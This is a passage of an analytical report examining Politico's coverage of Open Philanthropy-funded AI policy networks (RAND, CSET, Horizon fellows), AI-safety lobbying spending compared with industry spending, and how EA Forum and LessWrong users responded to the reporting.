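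Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, took up the dispute in a letter to Matheny dated 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz wrote that Matheny had admitted RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, and that a spokesperson later "tried to minimize" it as initial recommendations for some provisions. He contrasted this with Politico's report of substantial written drafts, particularly for Section 4, which required developers of powerful models to report to the government. He also wrote that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made in Senate testimony in September 2023. He gave RAND two weeks to explain its role in detail and list everyone there who had worked on the order.

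The overlap with Alstott's testimony does not show who wrote the order, since other people could have recommended the same things. Still, RAND acknowledges that it influenced the text. How much of the order RAND drafted remains in dispute.

Cruz was less careful about the money, calling Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Its money came mostly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, and the known grant involving OpenAI went from Open Philanthropy to the company. Much of the letter also concerned an alleged government plan to censor speech, which has little to do with Bordelon's charge. Cruz did point out another overlap, that Matheny also sat on Horizon's board by then.

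### The other research centres

CSET, whose founding director was Matheny, acknowledged that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor. Its spokesperson, Tessa Baker, said it kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research projects and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised the harms AI does now. The claim about its researchers is more useful because outsiders can check it against what CSET publishes. Discretion over each project does less to protect a centre's independence when the centre depends on one donor for nearly all its money and needs that donor to renew its funding.

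The conflict-of-interest charge against CSET resurfaced in April 2026 in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny had brought Ben Buchanan from CSET to the White House while serving there himself, and Buchanan worked on limits on chip exports that Anthropic later supported. Taxpayers covered Buchanan's salary, because the government reimbursed Georgetown for it every month. Buchanan replied that he had broken no law or ethics rule and that he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, and it had no evidence that Anthropic or Moskovitz had asked for the export limits.

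Alexa Whaley, a spokesperson for the Center for a New American Security, said the center "does not take institutional positions on policy issues" and accepts money from many sources if the purpose fits its mission. This hardly answers Bordelon's point, because he had written about one researcher, Paul Scharre, who can influence Congress under his own name whether or not his employer takes a position.

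Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University who had spent time at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, made a more direct accusation. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, she claimed that her superiors at the center repeatedly pressed researchers to concentrate on "global catastrophic biological risks", even at the expense of other topics, and that the explicit purpose was to win future grants from Open Philanthropy. If she is right, the funder affected research without giving any instructions, because people wanted its money.

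The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" Open Philanthropy's first grant in 2016. It said its work "is not directed toward existential threats" and that Open Philanthropy had not funded it to study them. But Connell had complained of pressure to stress *catastrophic* risks, a much broader category than existential ones. A pandemic that killed tens of millions of people would be a catastrophe but would not come close to ending humanity. The centre's statement about existential threats could therefore be true even if Connell was right about the pressure.

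Bordelon published no document to support her account. Several other researchers made related complaints anonymously, saying they feared losing money from funders linked to effective altruism. Their fear is some evidence of the funder's power, but the complaints are very hard to check because they are anonymous.

### Berger on speculation and crowding out

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, sent Bordelon a statement for the same December article. He mostly addressed the charge that catastrophic AI risks are speculative. He wrote that data on such events is "inherently limited because they haven't happened yet", but that this does not make the concern unfounded when so much is at stake. He recalled that critics had also derided Open Philanthropy's work on pandemics as speculative, and that "as COVID emerged we wished we had done more sooner".

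The comparison shows that a warning can sound far-fetched and still be right. It doesn't show that the warning about AI is right, and pandemics, unlike the feared AI outcomes, had happened many times before Covid. Berger acknowledged "genuine and important expert disagreement", but said that a broad set of experts now recognised the risks of AI and that people should weigh the arguments rather than dismiss them. Venkatasubramanian had asked how likely the feared outcomes were and how anyone knew, but Berger's published remarks included no estimate.

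Berger answered the charge of crowding out by saying it was a mistake to treat his organisation's focus as "a dismissal of all other research". Levine had said in October that Open Philanthropy also funded many AI policy groups that did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe, though Bordelon's article gives no names or sums. RAND's Hiday said that analysts can and should discuss both kinds of risk at once.

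All three described what the funder and its grantees intend or are able to do. Raji and Venkatasubramanian worried about the effect on Congress, which has limited time for technology whatever anyone intends. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat active on AI, gave Bordelon a small piece of evidence for that worry when he said that very few of the tech-funded groups that came to him about AI asked for rules on biased facial recognition. Samuel Hammond, an economist sympathetic to effective altruism, answered that billions of dollars had gone into identity politics on the other side. His figure covered a much wider field than AI policy, where Hanson thought the money was "overwhelmingly lopsided" towards effective altruists.

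Open Philanthropy's later statements make the question of conflicting interests harder to avoid. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy has given more than $580 million to build a field of research on catastrophic AI risk. The article quotes a 2024 blog post in which Berger wrote that without the organisation's grantees "policymakers would have been slower to act". Tuna said that bias and lost jobs also deserve attention, but that her organisation could contribute more by working on the safety of increasingly capable systems.

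That is a normal way for a foundation to choose a cause, and faster action on one risk does not have to slow action on another. But Berger was claiming that the grants had changed what policymakers did, and he has not said whether the grants also took attention away from bias, privacy or copyright.

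## What did EA Forum and LessWrong users object to, and what did they grant?

Readers on the EA Forum complained mostly about Bordelon's tone and his use of evidence, and some of them accepted his central points about money and access. Not many people took part. Three discussions of his articles drew 24 comments and involved at most twenty people, far too few to speak for effective altruists in general:

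- In October 2023, a user named Calum posted the Horizon article on the EA Forum. The post reached a score of 36, the forum's tally of votes, and drew eight comments.
- On 21 January 2024, Gaensbauer (2024), in *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles on Effective Altruism*, shared a list of Bordelon's articles and the reporting he had cited. It appeared on both sites. On the EA Forum it scored only 5 and drew nine comments from four people, with Gaensbauer writing five of them.
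- In May 2024, a post quoting Bordelon's new article on the industry's lobbyists scored 97 and drew seven comments.

Two policy-minded LessWrong users also discussed the Politico articles in a long public dialogue in autumn 2023. They were more sympathetic to Bordelon than most people in the three threads.

### Did Bordelon describe a conspiracy?

Calum thought the article implied that Open Philanthropy and EA were "extending shadowy tendrils into government policy". In the January thread, a user named gergo was amused that so much of the media saw EA as "some coordinated illuminati-like movement".

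In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon described a "sprawling web of AI influence" and quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian on a playbook of "planting various people in various places". It is fair to call that insinuation, but "shadowy" was Calum's word, and Bordelon did not write "conspiracy" in the article.

The headline also went too far in suggesting that the network had taken over Washington, because the network soon lost the argument about licensing. By May 2024, Representative Ted Lieu, who had been "freaked out" by advanced AI a year earlier, was telling Bordelon he would need to know what the threat was before he legislated. Representative Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House AI Task Force, called licences for frontier models "the wrong path". Senator Todd Young, whose office had hosted a Horizon fellow, thought the government's existing steps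 were mostly appropriate.

The charge of secrecy is harder to dismiss, because people inside the community made it too. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and OliviaJ, who had moved to Washington to work on AI policy, both said they were glad that Politico had published its reporting.

Habryka said he had often heard second-hand of effective altruists in Washington who recruited others into important policy jobs, asked them to play down their personal connections and punished people who talked openly. OliviaJ gave a milder example from her own experience. A few people in AI governance had asked her to play down their friendship if anyone asked how they knew each other, though they were outside Washington and not central to the field.

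Habryka's other example was a public exchange. A senator who had already mentioned apocalyptic risks from AI asked Jason Matheny of RAND how likely they were and how soon they might come. Matheny said he did not know. Habryka took this as deliberate vagueness, but it could also have been an honest answer, since experts disagree widely on the question.

OliviaJ was more forgiving of discretion. She had heard of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they brought up existential risk, and she found it hard to explain AI takeover in a short meeting. She often mentioned takeover briefly, then moved on to misuse by terrorists or foreign adversaries, a risk that was also real and easier to follow. But she accepted that this could mislead officials about how worried she and her colleagues were.

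Habryka suggested that somebody approach Bordelon and admit that "we are kind of a bit conspiratorial, sorry about that". In return, Bordelon would take seriously the possibility that people in AI safety feared a catastrophe and were not trying to profit from AI. Habryka agreed with Open Philanthropy about motives, but his view of disclosure was close to that of David Skaggs, the former congressman who had accused the funder of masking its ties. In a note he added to *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, Habryka said he was not happy with the word "conspiracy", by which he meant a well-coordinated group that tries hard to hide its existence from people who would object.

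His practical worry was a backlash if officials suddenly discovered a close-knit group with a shared ideology and no visible membership. He expected a "McCarthy-esque immune reaction" in which they would suspect everybody. OliviaJ thought the publicity had so far done very little to block anyone's work, and hoped this would persuade others to be more open.

One commenter in the January thread somewhat undercut the jokes about the Illuminati by proposing that the community collect criticism in person, through a closed, centralised process. The commenter warned that hostile researchers were reading both forums for ways to damage EA. Gaensbauer disagreed, arguing that people who wanted damaging information could already get it from plenty of critics and whistleblowers, and that journalists who invented conspiracy theories would do so whatever appeared on the forum.

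### Did he hold critics to a lower standard?

A commenter in the October thread argued that Bordelon demanded much less evidence from EA's critics than from its defenders. The commenter cited Venkatasubramanian, who complained about "a push" to make long-term risk the only thing anyone should care about and mocked it with "Terminator, blah blah blah". Bordelon named nobody who held that view, and RAND's spokesperson said in the same article that analysts should discuss both kinds of risk.

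Another commenter objected to the passage that follows Mike Levine's argument that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups. Bordelon replied that "many AI experts" disputed this, but named only Venkatasubramanian. The first quotation was about scaring lawmakers, which has nothing to do with who would pay for a licence. The second, that limits on "risky" AI would favour today's leaders, was relevant but came without a reason. The commenter called this a refutation "without any arguments".

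That criticism is right about the passage but too harsh on the article. Much earlier, Bordelon had quoted Deborah Raji, who expected the opposite of what Levine predicted because, she said, only some companies could afford to comply. He also printed Levine's argument at length and kept his italics. The commenter, who liked Levine's argument, added that policy would "obviously" have to follow it, so its truth depended on rules Congress had not yet written.

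The complaint is stronger when applied to how Bordelon checked claims. When Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied screening applicants for their beliefs, he found an old recruitment document and quoted it against them, which was good reporting. But he let Tim Stretton describe the fellows as staff inserted by the AI industry without asking whether a foundation with ties to AI companies counts as the industry.

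### Did he ignore what effective altruists had written?

One commenter responded to Venkatasubramanian's questions about the likelihood of catastrophe by saying that the EA community had "spilled heaps of words" on each of them, and that a few minutes of searching would have turned up that writing. Others complained that journalists wrote about EA without mentioning its work on global poverty or health.

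Bordelon's October article does not explain why someone might expect advanced AI to escape human control, though it covers who funds people who worry about this and which critics reject the idea. He also called EA "fixated" on existential risks from AI, which left out a large part of the movement. His December article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, was better on both counts. It described EA's origins in measurable charity and included a defence from Open Philanthropy's chief executive.

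One forum user thought the community shared the blame. This user argued that effective altruists may have written thousands of posts on AI risk, but they wrote them for each other, in jargon, and assumed that readers already accepted the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The user also thought a small group of AI enthusiasts dominated the forum and gave outsiders a false idea of what most effective altruists cared about. If so, a reporter who followed the advice to read more of the forum might still have concluded that effective altruists were fixated on AI.

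When asked for examples of uncomfortable questions a journalist might raise, the same person contrasted AI safety spending with the work of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that estimates how much good each donation does. The person said EA was supposed to rest on evidence, but in 2023 the case for spending on AI safety seemed to consist of arguments, and estimates of when powerful AI would arrive varied "immensely". A commenter in the May thread made much the same point about measuring impact, and said safety advocates had not been clear or convincing enough about the risks.

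These comments weaken the objection but don't refute it. Venkatasubramanian could have found many answers to his questions, but no agreement on the likelihoods. Bordelon could have explained that disagreement in a paragraph.

### Is philanthropy sinister and company lobbying normal?

The top comment in the May 2024 thread accused Bordelon of treating industry lobbying as "business as usual but philanthropy as weird and possibly nefarious". The article under discussion is evidence against this, because in it Bordelon called the campaign led by IBM and Meta "the new influence web", nearly the same phrase he had used for Open Philanthropy. He also reported that the campaign had already caused key lawmakers to soften their language about AI.

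Bordelon had also covered corporate money before. In November 2023, he and Hailey Fuchs wrote about the business that AI policy was bringing to lobbyists, and in December he reported on Senate fellows whom technology companies helped fund. Gaensbauer, who had taken part in EA since 2011, had read several of Bordelon's articles on other technology lobbies. He found the ones on EA no more critical and doubted that Bordelon was "especially hostile to EA". He expected Bordelon to turn next to another Silicon Valley lobby, which Bordelon did in May, after one more article about AI safety groups.

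That article, from February 2024, is the best evidence for the objection. Bordelon reported that the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, two nonprofits that want stricter rules for advanced AI, had registered their first lobbyists. Each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023. The headline called the groups "doomsayers", and Bordelon wrote that critics saw "a well-funded smokescreen to head off regulation and competition".

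Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, replied that the risks of AI "remain neglected" and that the technology was in danger of outpacing work on them. This answered the claim that the groups were a distraction, but not the claim about competition. The Center for AI Policy's proposals answer the smokescreen charge better. It wanted developers to be liable for severe harms, permits for "high-risk" systems and a regulator with power to pause AI projects in an emergency. A company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for those. The critics' theory is still less absurd than it first sounds, because the permits could keep out smaller rivals and a debate about emergencies could take time from rules on jobs or discrimination.

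A magazine sceptical of the technology industry made the fullest case about the money. In The Technoskeptic's *Once You See the Big Tech Bias*, the magazine accused Bordelon and his editors of leaving out what the other side spent. It cited a CNBC report, with data from the watchdog OpenSecrets, that put lobbying by companies and others active on AI at $957 million in 2023. These sums cover different things:

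| Who spent it | Period | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | October to December 2023 | About $100,000 | The group's lobbying |
| Center for AI Safety | October to December 2023 | About $100,000 | The group's lobbying |
| Companies and others active on AI | All of 2023 | $957 million | Lobbying on every issue, including AI |

If the companies spent evenly through the year, they spent about $239 million in the last three months, nearly 1,200 times the two nonprofits' combined spending. Much of that money went on taxes, trade and other subjects. But the nonprofits would have matched the companies' spending on AI only if less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the $239 million went on it.

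The Technoskeptic assumed that a fifth of the company total concerned AI, estimated a full year's spending by three safety groups, and calculated a ratio of at least 200 to one. A fifth was probably too high, because it would mean about $191 million in 2023. AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). If the two counts are comparable, the 2023 ratio was at most about 140 to one.

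Not everyone on the larger side opposed safety rules, either. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 3,410 hirings of lobbyists for AI issues in 2023, more than twice the number in 2022. The hirings involved 2,136 people, because some worked for several clients. Public Citizen also reported that the technology industry accounted for only about a fifth of the hirings, with banks, health companies and telecoms firms among the others. A hospital group that lobbies on medical software may have no opinion about frontier models. Public Citizen's count is useful evidence because the group had helped organise the September 2023 briefing on AI's present harms and so had no reason to make effective altruists look outnumbered.

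The lobbying totals also leave out the money Bordelon wrote about in October. Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND, for example, would not count as lobbying by the two nonprofits. Robin Hanson's remark about lopsided money was about funding for AI policy fellows and staff. He could be right about fellowships even though companies spent far more on lobbyists. Bordelon's October article should have included the companies' lobbying for proportion, and the forum's defenders should have addressed the fellowship funding.

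### What commenters conceded about Open Philanthropy and Horizon

Some of the frankest criticism of Open Philanthropy came from people who disliked the Politico article. The October commenter who complained of uneven standards also worried that EA funders avoided funding public campaigns to pause AI in order to keep their influence inside the companies. If so, the commenter thought, this was "an unhealthy dynamic".

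Another participant in that thread called the point about conflicts of interest through investments, board seats and marriage "a very reasonable thing to say". This person believed Open Philanthropy had tried not to use the fellows for selfish ends, but did not think people who trusted it less were acting in bad faith. They had a hunch, with 70 per cent confidence, that Horizon would not look unusually risky compared with other corporations and foundations that court Congress, and asked for evidence either way. The AAAS fellows with company funding are some evidence for the hunch, though Horizon's dependence on a single funder in its first two years counts against it.

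OliviaJ drew a similar distinction in her dialogue with Habryka. She thought it was fair to say that effective altruists had conflicts of interest through OpenAI and Anthropic, but wrong to say they served the selfish interests of billionaires.

The user who had criticised the forum's jargon went further, writing that Open Philanthropy's influence on Congress "is also a fact". Open Philanthropy certainly has access to Congress, but that doesn't show that the fellows changed any law. The user expected downvotes for saying this, and asked what a journalist would think of a community that downvotes awkward questions.

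Habryka later criticised Horizon on the EA Forum for saying little in public. He said Horizon and Open Philanthropy took the same approach to public relations: "They don't make public statements." He thought Horizon would agree to almost any request from its funder about messaging, and that a more outspoken group with the same mission would find it harder to get funding.

The first part is close to the truth, since both organisations have replied to Bordelon's charges almost entirely through reporters. The part about messaging is Habryka's guess, as is his claim that Horizon's funding would have been at risk if the public had come to associate it with the political right, because Dustin Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that Horizon had fellows with senators of both parties. That doesn't refute Habryka,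 who accepted that Open Philanthropy would fund bipartisan work and was talking about Horizon's public image.

An EA Forum user with the same name as Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, later argued against blaming the AI safety movement for its conflict with the industry. He accepted that people could ask whether seeking influence had been "strategically costly". But he thought companies with money at stake would have fought regulation anyway, and that the movement's pursuit of power had only led an opposition "that was always latently there" to organise. This may well be true of the companies, but Habryka's warning was about officials and the public, who had no commercial reason to be hostile and might object only when they learned what people had kept from them.
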